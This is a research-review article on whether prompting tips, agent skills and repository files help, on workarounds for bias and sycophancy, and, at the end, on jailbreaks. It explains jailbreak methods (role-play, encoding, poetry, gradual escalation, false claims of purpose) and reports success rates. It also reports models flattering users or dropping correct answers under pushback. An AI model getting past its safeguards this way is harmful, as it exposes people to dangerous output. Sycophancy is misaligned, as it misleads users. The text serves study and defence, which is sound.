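*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) suggested the opposite. On GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, neutral and very polite prompts generally did better than very rude ones. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, except in a few humanities subjects, particularly philosophy and law. The effect shrank when the researchers combined all the subjects. Emotional remarks also have little effect. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026), encouraging remarks written by people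 raised accuracy by 2.2%, and angry ones lowered it by 0.1%.

Results on individual questions explain why studies of tone can disagree. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with doctorates in the relevant subject get about 65% of them right. Each model answered every question 100 times with each of four prompts, giving 19,800 answers per prompt for each model.

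The researchers asked each question 100 times because the models often answered the same question differently, even on the setting meant to reduce random variation. They used three standards for passing a question: all 100 answers correct, at least 90 correct, and at least 51 correct. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o passed about 30% of the questions under the strictest standard and nearly half under the most lenient. The strictest standard suits uses where no error is acceptable, while the most lenient suits a user who asks several times and takes the most common answer.

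Two of the prompts differed only in tone, with one beginning "Please answer the following question" and the other "I order you to answer the following question". GPT-4o performed about the same with both, with no significant difference under any of the three standards. GPT-4o-mini's pass rate was 6.6 points higher with "please" under the lenient standard, but not under the other two, and one result among so many comparisons may be chance.

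Tone sometimes made a very large difference on individual questions. GPT-4o was correct 61 percentage points more often with one wording on one question, and 63 points more often with the opposite wording on another. These effects cancelled out across the whole test. A user who rewords a failed question and then gets the right answer may have seen a real effect, but recommending the same wording for other questions is a mistake, because nobody knows in advance which ones will benefit. Meincke and colleagues could not explain why these questions did.

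Format had a more consistent effect. The standard prompt included an instruction to reply with "The correct answer is" followed by the model's choice. Removing this instruction reduced the share of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly all 100 times by 8.6 points, and GPT-4o-mini's share by 12.1 points. The difference disappeared under the lenient standard, so the instruction seems to have made the models more consistent without helping them solve more problems. Meincke and colleagues warn that its effect is likely to vary with the model and the task.

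### How a useless tip gains a reputation

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 60% of the time whatever the prompt, and 200 people each try a new tip five times. The chance of five successes in a row is 0.6 to the fifth power, or about 0.078, so about 16 of the 200 people will get five successes. If those 16 are the only people who post about the tip, readers will find 16 reports with a total of 80 successes and no failures.

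Few people would have a strong reason to contradict them, because only about two of the 200 would see the tip fail all five times. Most of the rest would get mixed results, which seldom seem worth posting. Even a tip that lowered the success rate to 50% could win praise this way, since about six people would still see five successes.

Detecting a modest improvement takes far more than five attempts. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 70% success rate from a 60% one takes roughly 350 attempts with the tip and another 350 without it. Forum users can't be expected to run that many, but they can run the original prompt several times before trying the tip, and will often find that the prompt already works some of the time.

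### What a skill contains and when the agent loads it

An instruction file can tell an agent something specific about the work, unlike a tip such as "think step by step", which is the same for every task. Programmers commonly use two types. A repository file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, describes one software project, and the agent loads all of it at the start of every session. A skill covers a type of task, and the agent loads most of it only when needed.

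A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. The file starts with a name and a short description, which should say what the skill does and when to use it. Instructions follow, and the folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference documents. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the name and description at about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and the recommended limit for the instructions at 5,000. The agent decides from the description whether to load the rest, so a skill with a vague description may never be used, even if its instructions are excellent.

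The directory skills.sh listed over 90,000 public skills in early 2026 and more than 1.55 million by September, according to Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *SWE-Skills-Bench*. They note that people can install a public skill immediately but have no standard way to test whether it helps.

### Tests of skills

Unlike most tests of tips, recent tests of skills include models from 2026. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 87 tasks from eight fields, most of which would take a specialist at least an hour. It ran each task with and without skills that experts had selected for it, on 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the program that connects the model to files and tools. Skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved, by between 4 and 26 percentage points. The open-weight model GLM 5.1 succeeded 58.4% of the time with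 skills, compared with 51.5% for GPT-5.5 without them.

These gains are probably larger than users should expect from a typical downloaded skill. Experts chose the skills to suit the tasks, and Li and colleagues rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that 16 of 84 tasks in an earlier edition of the test had lower success rates with skills. The largest drop was 39 points.

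On three combinations, Li and colleagues had the agent write its own skills and then attempt the task with only those. Success rates were 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never found the skills it had written, and sometimes it followed skills that were wrong.

Han and colleagues took 98 public skills for software work and created ten tasks for each, designed to use the skill's advertised function. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every task once with the skill and once without it, which made 3,920 pairs of attempts. On average, the code passed 76.6% of the checks without the skill and 76.9% with it. In 69% of the pairs, the result was identical.

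Only six of the 98 skills had a statistically significant effect, with four helping and two doing harm. Chance alone could produce about five such results at the usual threshold, so some of the smaller effects may not be real. But ten tasks per skill is too few to detect small benefits, so some of the other 92 may help a little.

The largest effects are more convincing because they appeared on all four combinations. A skill about Viper, a library that reads a program's settings, raised the average score by 17.7 points. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill but in only 20 without it. When they didn't use it, they often wrote a replacement that failed the checks. A skill about running several operations at once in Python lowered the score by 17 points.

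Skills can do harm even when their content is relevant. In one task, the instructions told the agent to put four files in a particular folder. The skill contained a template for almost the same kind of file, but with a different location. Claude Haiku 4.5 copied the location from the template and failed 14 of the 16 checks. Without the skill, it put the files in the right place and passed all 16. Han and colleagues recommend that skills describe a procedure briefly and avoid detailed templates with fixed paths and values.

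The same skill could also help in one harness and hurt in another. With the model Kimi K2.6, 40 of the 98 skills had opposite effects in Codex and Claude Code, though many of these differences were small enough to be noise. When people recommend a skill, the harness they used may therefore matter as well as the model.

Skills helped less with software than with most other areas in SkillsBench, with a gain of 11.6 points. This explains part of the difference between the two studies, and the choice of skills and tasks probably explains much of the rest.

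Both studies also made it easy to find the right skill. Li and colleagues supplied the relevant skills with each task, and Han and colleagues told the agent to load the one they were testing. Normally an agent has to choose from a library. In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026), a small search model ranked the right skill first 70.5% of the time among five similar skills and 53.4% of the time among 100. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), agents searched a collection of 34,000 skills and, without the hand-picked skills for a task, did little better than agents with no skills. A user who installs dozens of overlapping skills may make each of them less useful.

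*SkillBuffBench* (2026) is a benchmark designed to separate how much a skill's content helps from how hard the skill is to find. It compares performance with no skill, with a skill chosen by a person, and with a skill chosen automatically from a library. But several of its skills belong to contributors who have not released the text, so outsiders can't examine those instructions.

### Tests of repository files

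More than 60,000 public software projects have a repository file, and the companies that make coding agents recommend adding one. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help agents fix bugs and add features. It used 300 tasks from a standard test and 138 from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written such files. Four coding agents attempted the tasks without a file and with a file the agent had generated. On the 138 tasks, they also worked with the developers' file.

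Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The effect on cost was clearer, with generated files making the work 20% to 23% more expensive and the developers' files making it up to 19% more expensive.

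The agents did respond to the files. They used one software tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it did not. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the project, which caused much of the extra cost. Many files included an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues advise against generated files for now and suggest that developers write down only requirements that an agent could not learn from the project's existing documentation.

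A smaller test on newer models also found no clear improvement in success. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on up to 17 tasks from three projects. Claude succeeded in 53% of attempts without a context file and 56% with one, while Codex succeeded in 59% without and 57% with. With so few tasks, the test could have missed a considerable effect. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting a ten-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

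Khatri also examined attempts that had nearly succeeded. In one, the agent built an entire feature correctly except for a single bug. In another, it chose the wrong design. The agents had failed at the programming itself, and no fact about the project would have helped.

The clearest benefit was in time. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the warning and 2.4 times with it, and finished about a quarter sooner with it. The comparison covered only five tasks and one agent, and Khatri calls it exploratory. But he also cites a study by Lulla and colleagues in which repository files reduced running time and the amount of text the agent produced, so the effect on cost may depend on what the file contains.

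*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that text loaded in every session uses tokens every time, so it should be included only if it helps enough to justify them. It adds that a short project-specific command may meet this standard by preventing failed attempts.

### The quality of published skills

In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) analysed 238 skill files, each from a different popular project. They gathered advice from 29 web sources, condensed it into 26 recommendations, and counted each departure as a flaw. All but one of the files had at least one flaw, and the average was 10.5 per file. The most common flaw, found in 94% of files, was a lack of guidance to stop the agent skipping required steps. In 142 files with a revision history, skill authors rarely corrected flaws they had introduced.

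These figures sound worse than they are. The study measured departures from advice rather than failed tasks, and some of that advice was simply the majority view among websites that disagreed. A language model did most of the checking, and about one in five of the flaws it reported on a test sample was a false alarm. Twenty of the 26 flaws are things missing from the file, such as examples, warnings or a plan. Adding them all would make the file longer, which could cause other problems.

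Zhang and colleagues checked 138,133 public skills from 20,556 projects against a different list of 31 defects. They found at least one in 91.8% of the files, but only 2.5 on average. Some are trivial, such as a heading that repeats the skill's name (44%). A more serious defect, missing guidance on when to use the skill, appeared in more than half of the files. In a simple keyword search, skills with sound descriptions came up first 88.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the others. Agents normally use a language model to choose skills, so the gap may be different in practice.

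The two lists sometimes contradict each other. Hong and colleagues count a missing example as a flaw, while Zhang and colleagues found that 32% of files had too many. Zhang and colleagues also treat assigning a role ("you are a...") as a defect, because a new role can conflict with the agent's other instructions. Hong and colleagues found an expert role in only 1.3% of cases, so skill authors seem to have little use for one.

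At least 14% of the files in the larger study were marked as AI-generated, and these had more safety and portability problems than the rest. Agents in SkillsBench did worse with skills they had written themselves, so people who publish AI-generated files without testing them may be sharing instructions that lower performance.

### Why some workarounds last

Because models are sensitive to wording, asking the same question in several ways can be more reliable than searching for the best prompt. Salinas and Morstatter combined ChatGPT's answers to differently formatted versions of each question and took the most common one. This gave 79.9% accuracy, slightly better than any single version. The largest Llama model also did best this way, at 69.3%. The disadvantage is that the user has to ask each question several times.

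Models can handle only a limited amount of text at once (their context), which favours short instructions. Khatri cites research showing that models often make poor use of material in the middle of a long prompt, even when the prompt fits. In SkillsBench, sets of up to three skill modules did better than larger collections. Most skill authors keep their files short. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that 11,497 software skills averaged 2,078 tokens, although the longest had 37,499.

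The largest gains came from knowledge that the model lacked. In SkillsBench, skills raised success rates by 28.8 points in natural science but only 9.7 in mathematics. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to how well the models' training already covered each field's procedures. A skill can therefore lose its value when a better model comes out. Han and colleagues tested a skill that explains how to run a particular kind of software test. It raised the score of Codex with GPT-5.4-mini by 41 points, because without it the agent installed the necessary tools in only four of ten tasks. The other three combinations of agent and model already installed them in at least nine, and the skill gave them no consistent benefit.

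## Workarounds for biased or flattering answers

Researchers can test a tip for better answers by comparing the AI's responses with an answer key. Tips for reducing bias are harder to test because there is often no single right answer. For example, nobody can look up how many of ten pictured nurses should be men. A tip can also overcorrect, or shift the bias to something the user did not mention, so a test has to measure more than the reduction in the original bias.

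### Stereotyped people in images

Someone who asks an image model for "a mover helping with relocation" will probably get a picture of a man. The usual advice is to specify the attribute, in this case by asking for a woman. Early models often ignored such requests. According to *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025), the first version of Stable Diffusion still showed people of colour when the prompt was "a poor white person".

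A newer model complies more often, but mostly when the request agrees with the stereotype. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,831 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same scene, but one leaves out the attribute, one states the stereotypical attribute, and one states its opposite. The open-weight model Qwen-Image made three pictures for each prompt, and another model labelled what they showed. When the prompt left out the attribute, 52% of pictures showed the stereotype and 5% showed its opposite.

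When the prompt named the stereotypical attribute, Qwen-Image drew it 72% of the time, compared with 48% for the opposite attribute. In scenes where all three default pictures had shown the stereotype, requests for it succeeded 97% of the time, and requests for the opposite succeeded 54% of the time. Another 31% of requests for the opposite produced the stereotype instead. When the prompt asked for "a woman mover", Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture the researchers sampled.

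Dai and colleagues kept only the 39% of tested scenes in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, so ordinary prompts would give less extreme results. They found the same gap in Stable Diffusion 3. Two commercial models, GPT Image 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, were by default about as stereotyped as Qwen-Image, but the study did not measure how well they follow explicit requests.

Other users add a general request for diversity. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested this on five image models and five occupations, with ten pictures per occupation for each type of prompt. People labelled the pictures by perceived gender and race. The table shows the results for chief executives.

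| Model | Women, neutral prompt | Women, diversity prompt | White, neutral prompt | White, diversity prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 70% | 100% | 10% | 40% |
| Imagen 4.0 | 50% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 56% | 33% | 100% | 60% |
| Stable Diffusion XL Turbo | 0% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Grok-2 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 30% |

Grok-2 went from drawing no women to drawing only women, while FLUX drew fewer women than before. Stable Diffusion's nurses went from all white to all Black. Raza and colleagues did no significance tests. With ten pictures, a change like FLUX's could easily be chance, but a swing from none to all is much harder to explain as chance.

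Naming one attribute in a prompt can also make the others less varied. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, tested eight image models on 1,024 prompts. Some named only an occupation ("a botanist"), and some added an attribute ("an Asian botanist"). They scored only the attributes that the prompt left open, which were more skewed when the prompt named another attribute. For instance, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. A user who needs 50 varied pictures would have to vary ethnicity and age as well as gender.

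Some of the skew comes from a step that users do not see. Newer image systems often pass the user's prompt through a language model, which interprets and expands it according to a system prompt. When Park and colleagues removed the system prompt, the language model's version of a neutral request contained far fewer gendered words. People who use such a system through a website usually can't remove the system prompt themselves.

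Asking a language model to make an image prompt "less stereotypical" does not reliably help if the user doesn't know which stereotype to avoid. Dai and colleagues tried this and scored the pictures from 0 to 100 for both low bias and faithfulness to the scene. The score fell slightly, from 27.4 to 26.6. When they told the language model which stereotype to avoid, the score rose to 36.0, but the improvement was not significant when a different model judged the pictures.

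### Flattery

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for sycophancy in conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company reports finding it in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

Users advise one another to word questions neutrally, hide which view is their own, and give the model standing instructions to criticise. One blog post, *Prompting Strategies to Reduce AI Sycophancy* (2025), recommends asking for three other perspectives, including at least one that challenges the user's view.

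Neutral wording is the best-supported workaround. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute took 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each into ten statements that made or denied the same claim, some beginning "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all 440 prompts ten times each, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 then graded the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15. Answers to the questions showed almost no sycophancy, while answers to the statements showed more, especially when the user sounded certain.

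The researchers then compared ways of correcting the problem. On their statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic, uncorrected statements scored 1.13. Telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic" reduced this to 0.51, and telling it to rephrase the statement as a question before answering reduced it to 0.16. The score was lowest, at −0.55, when a separate model rephrased the statement and the answering model never received the original. Users can get much the same effect by asking a question instead of making a statement.

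Having the model change "I believe" to "the user believes" reduced sycophancy from 1.42 to 1.19, much less than the plain instruction, which reduced it to 0.73. But "the user believes" still attributes the view to the person in the conversation. Dubois and colleagues did not test what happens when someone hides that a view or a piece of work is their own, for example by presenting their essay as a colleague's. The sycophancy they measured was mild, with a median score of 1 out of 15.

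In another test, a standing instruction made some models more sycophantic. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) gave six models yes-or-no questions from debate websites and added a remark that favoured one answer. They divided how often a model said yes when the remark favoured yes by how often it said yes when the remark favoured no. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, so 0 means the remark had no effect and 1 means the model said yes ten times as often when the remark favoured yes. The instruction "Do not be sycophantic" somewhat lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 but raised the score of Llama 4 Scout.

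A longer prompt with ten worked examples did better. In each example, the model considered what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. For users who sounded certain, this prompt cut Opus's score from 1.40 to 0.02. A score of 1.40 means the model said yes about 25 times as often when users favoured yes as when they favoured no. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to contradict confident users, and the longer prompt pushed it too far, so that it said yes less than half as often when they favoured yes as when they favoured no. The comparison somewhat favours the longer prompt, because that prompt let models write out their reasoning, while the plain instruction allowed only a one-word answer.

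Bhalla and Gligorić report that their method did not stop models responding to real evidence, but other corrections might. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model made less sycophantic may become worse at changing its answer when the user is right. A standing instruction to criticise carries the same risk, since a model that has to find fault will find some in good work too. Repeatedly challenging an answer is no safer as a way to check it. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which asking "Are you sure?" led models to abandon correct answers.

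### Order in comparisons

People also ask models to choose between two drafts, products or job applications. A model used this way, called a judge, may favour an option because of its position in the prompt. The standard workaround is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time.

Suppose a judge would pick answer A 55% of the time if order had no effect, but whichever answer comes first gains ten percentage points. The judge then picks A 65% of the time when A comes first and 45% of the time when B comes first. Averaging the two gives 55%, the rate without the order effect.

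Averaging the two orders cancels out the bonus for coming first only if both answers get the same bonus. Suppose a judge prefers A 55% of the time, and coming first adds ten points for A but only four for B. The judge would pick A 65% of the time when A comes first and 51% when B does, for an average of 58%. The error is always half the difference between the two bonuses. When one answer is much better, the judge may already pick it so often that it cannot gain the full bonus. If the judge prefers A 95% of the time, putting A first can add only five points, but putting B first can still take away ten. The judge would then pick A 100% and 85% of the time, and the average of 92.5% would understate its preference.

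Some models favour the second option over the first. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare pairs of summaries in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed with the order for 908 pairs, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. GPT-4o-mini did so in 273 of 329. DeepSeek V4 Flash had only 142 such pairs and a much weaker preference for the second position. *DIAL* (2026) notes that the effect also varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison. A user therefore can't measure the bias once and subtract it from every later result.

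Someone comparing a single pair of answers gets two verdicts, one for each order in which the answers are shown. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting the verdict if both orders agree and recording a tie if they don't. Swapping the answers is not enough when a judge picks a score from a list, because the order of the scores can also influence the choice. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) addresses this by repeating the question until every score has appeared equally often in every position.

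### Answers that are all alike

A chatbot asked several times for a joke about coffee may tell nearly the same one each time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported this repetition in more than 70 models and found that different models also gave strikingly similar answers. The workaround users share is to ask for several different answers at once.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version in which the user asks for five answers and the probability of each. Across ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, the resulting poems, stories and jokes were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when the user asked for one at a time. The news site VentureBeat soon published the method for general readers as a single sentence to add to any prompt.

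The researchers trace much of the problem to the human ratings used in training. Across 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, they found that people tended to rate the more conventional answer as more helpful. In their mathematical model, training on such ratings raises the original probability of each equally good answer to a power greater than one, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If the power is 2, two jokes with probabilities of 60% and 40% end up at 69% and 31%. A request for one joke therefore tends to produce the most typical joke. A request for five typically produces a list, which has to contain some variety.

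Asking for probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for up to 1,000 answers to questions with many possible answers and measured how much of the range they covered. At 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% when asked only for many answers and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model covered 92.4% without probabilities and 93.8% with them. The probabilities are also not a reliable guide to real frequencies. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tried to correct skewed "random" choices, in one case by telling a model that it had produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs.

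Models may also be less uniform than the original study suggested. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined its main example, a request for a metaphor about time, for which the study had reported only two kinds of answer. They collected 750 responses from 15 newer models. About 80% compared time to a river, but others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a calligrapher. Many of the rarer comparisons came from 132 responses in which the model offered several metaphors without being asked, which is what users of the workaround ask for. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increased measured diversity. Neither study asked people for metaphors, so it is unknown whether people would compare time to a river less often.

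### Why a prompt masks a bias

None of these techniques changes the model's parameters, so the next conversation starts from the same defaults. Standing instructions only repeat the correction automatically in each conversation. A user whose instructions work may think the model has become less flattering, while everyone else gets the same flattery as before.

The default still influences whatever the prompt leaves open, as the blonde engineers show, and sometimes overrides explicit instructions, as with the woman mover. Reversing the order of two answers makes the judge's bias push in opposite directions so that the user can average it out, but it doesn't reduce the bias itself.

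### Political slant and the choice of a standard

For political questions, people recommend asking for the strongest case on each side. There seems to be no published controlled test of this, so the evidence is indirect. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 participants rated leading models' answers to 200 prompts taken from Reddit users. Every model except Grok got more approval from liberals than from conservatives. Approval was also lower when the prompt was politically charged than when it raised the same issue neutrally, which suggests neutral wording helps here too.

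Some models present several views without being asked, so asking them for both sides would change little. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, presented several views in 98% of its answers to political opinion questions.

Asking for the strongest case on each side can also overcorrect for bias. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) uses a definition of neutrality modelled on Wikipedia's, under which an article should cover viewpoints in proportion and not exaggerate fringe ones. A user who asks this way, however, gets two persuasive arguments even if nearly all the evidence supports one of them. This is useful for a question about values, such as whether voting should be compulsory, but misleading for one about whether a vaccine works.

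People disagree about which answers are biased partly because they use different standards. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) counts a one-sided essay as neutral if the user asked for one and a refusal to write it as a failure of neutrality, though it requires balance on "should" questions. Someone who judges answers by whether they take a side would call the same essay biased. Measurements of a single model also conflict. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* cites one evaluation that places Grok among the left-leaning majority of models and another in which it is the only right-leaning model of eight.

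The same problem affects pictures. Park and colleagues measure bias as distance from equal shares of each group, so a model that matched a profession's real makeup could still score badly. Someone who wants pictures to reflect the current workforce would call that model's results accurate, while someone who wants to challenge the stereotype might be happy with Grok-2's all-female executives. More testing cannot settle the disagreement, because the two people want different things from the pictures.

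### Models altered to answer censored questions

Some developers deliberately build in a political slant. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its open-weight model R1 under rules set by the state. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how R1 either refuses to answer questions about topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests or Taiwan's status, or repeats the government's position. A sensitive question inside a longer request can also make R1 stop reasoning step by step.

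Other developers have released altered versions of R1. The best known is R1-1776, which the American search company Perplexity published in 2025. According to *R1dacted* (2025), Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model further to give factual answers. The altered model kept R1's performance on reasoning tests.

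Perplexity aimed to produce a model without ideological filtering. It is fairly easy to check whether the model now answers questions it used to refuse, but that does not show whether the change removed one bias without adding another. A new bias could come from the examples Perplexity chose to teach the model what to answer instead of the official line. The new answers may well be more accurate, and a model that describes the killings at the Tiananmen protests is plainly better than one that refuses to discuss them. But on disputed matters such as Taiwan's future, an answer that seems factual in Washington may seem partisan in Beijing, and perhaps in Taipei as well.

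In a fair test, researchers would ask R1 and R1-1776 matching questions about the Chinese, American and other governments, including topics outside the 300, and people with different politics would rate the answers. If the altered model had become more critical of China but less critical of the United States, one slant would have replaced another. No independent test of this kind seems to have been published. The evidence supports the claim that R1-1776 answers more questions, but not that it is unbiased.

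Developers made other altered versions of R1 by finding the parameters most associated with censorship and editing or removing them. This method doesn't supply new answers, so the model relies on what it learned elsewhere in training, which has its own biases. *Six misconceptions about large language models* rejects the idea that R1 would be neutral without its censorship.

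## What shared jailbreaks show about safety training

People who post working jailbreaks also give researchers examples of where a model's safety training fails. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) used such examples in *Jailbroken* to propose two general causes of these failures, and researchers still cite both.

### Conflicting aims and narrow safety training

Wei and colleagues call one reason jailbreaks work "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but a jailbreak can add harmless-looking instructions that are hard to follow while refusing. Training penalizes refusing harmless instructions, so the model tends to comply. Once it has begun an answer, a refusal is an unlikely continuation of the text.

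The researchers tested this on 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from ones that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test their models. One jailbreak added a list of rules about how to phrase the answer, and GPT-4 then answered 25% of the requests. When the researchers reversed the rules to encourage refusal, GPT-4 answered none, so the extra text alone didn't cause the failures.

The other cause, "mismatched generalization", is that safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can interpret. A model learns from an enormous range of writing, including foreign languages, computer formats and simple codes, but its safety training uses a much smaller set of examples, mostly in ordinary language. The model may therefore be able to interpret a request in an unusual form that doesn't resemble anything it was trained to refuse.

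A more capable model can be easier to attack with encoded requests. When Wei and colleagues tested such requests, GPT-3.5 usually couldn't decode them. GPT-4 could, and it answered about a third of those encoded with one method. Role-play, by contrast, worked better on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4.

Combining simple techniques worked best, succeeding on up to 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 84% with Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from the same year. For every request, at least one of 28 techniques worked on each model. The researchers then tried the three best techniques on 317 new requests, and at least one succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

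Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play jailbreak, including a popular one from JailbreakChat that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests. Anthropic had apparently trained it against harmful role-play. That training did not stop other jailbreak techniques from working, and it also led Claude to refuse a harmless question asked in the same role-play format.

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve either problem. GPT-4's training penalised the model for drifting too far from its behaviour before safety training, and this creates a trade-off between refusing and continuing the text, whatever the model's size. Larger models also understand more kinds of input, all of which safety training would have to cover. They conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A simpler classifier, for example, would miss a request written in a code that only the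 model can read.

The evidence for the two causes is indirect, because outsiders can't inspect how companies train their models. *Jailbroken* shows that jailbreaks designed around these causes work, which is good support but doesn't rule out other causes. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two causes a "prominent hypothesis" and said the reasons for such failures were not sufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested the narrow training explanation by combining techniques that a model could resist one at a time, on the theory that the combination would be less like anything in its safety training.

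### Role-play, disguise and gradual escalation

Most role-play jailbreaks depend on a conflict between training a model to refuse unsafe requests and training it to follow instructions and continue text consistently. The user gives the model detailed instructions for a character, and a refusal would break both the instructions and the style of the text so far. Wei and colleagues explain the DAN prompts this way. Ordinary role-play also depends on following instructions and matching a style, so a developer can't simply remove those abilities.

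Disguising a request works mostly because safety training is narrow. The user keeps the request but changes its form, for instance by encoding it, translating it or asking for an unusual format. According to a New York Times story in The Indian Express, researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by writing requests as poetry. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, said that nearly any change of style could work.

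In gradual escalation, the user starts with an acceptable question and moves towards a prohibited one over several messages. Wei and colleagues left such conversations for later research, but both causes could plausibly contribute. Each message may look little like the requests in the safety training, and after several helpful answers, another one is the most natural continuation. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that researchers at Cisco, a network equipment company, steered ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini past their safeguards within five turns.

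False claims about the user's purpose are harder to attribute to either cause. The security firm LayerX found that Claude would attack a computer network for a user who claimed to be testing its defences. Professional testers make the same request honestly. The model can't check who is asking, and more safety training can't supply that information. LayerX reported the problem to Anthropic, but it was still unresolved weeks later. The Indian Express points out that fixing it might also stop companies from using Claude to defend their networks.

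### A test built from public techniques

The models tested in *Jailbroken* are long obsolete, as are those that Shen and colleagues tested with jailbreaks from forums. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a more recent test from the nonprofit research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques from research papers, code repositories, forums, social media and chat servers, plus a few of their own. They rarely copied published prompts, because developers tend to block those that circulate widely. Instead, they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas.

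Twenty-three of the 67 techniques can carry a harmful request by themselves. The others strengthen an attack, change the form of the text, or follow up on the model's first answer. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester on their team chose another 500 that seemed likely to work.

They tried the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 each for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests with little or no legitimate use, and the other half were plainly harmful in their wording. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per area. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it passed again, they tried it on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked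 on at least three quarters of the 72.

| Model | Found by random search | Found with expert guidance | Total | Cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The expert tester's combinations were far more effective than random ones. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert's were also more likely to work in three or more areas. But both searches succeeded in roughly the same areas on the same models, so the expert mainly exploited weaknesses that random search had also found.

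The expert did better partly by knowing which techniques to leave out. Some techniques in the random combinations made no difference or slightly lowered the success rate. Like public prompting advice, some of which failed in controlled tests, public jailbreaking advice includes techniques that don't help.

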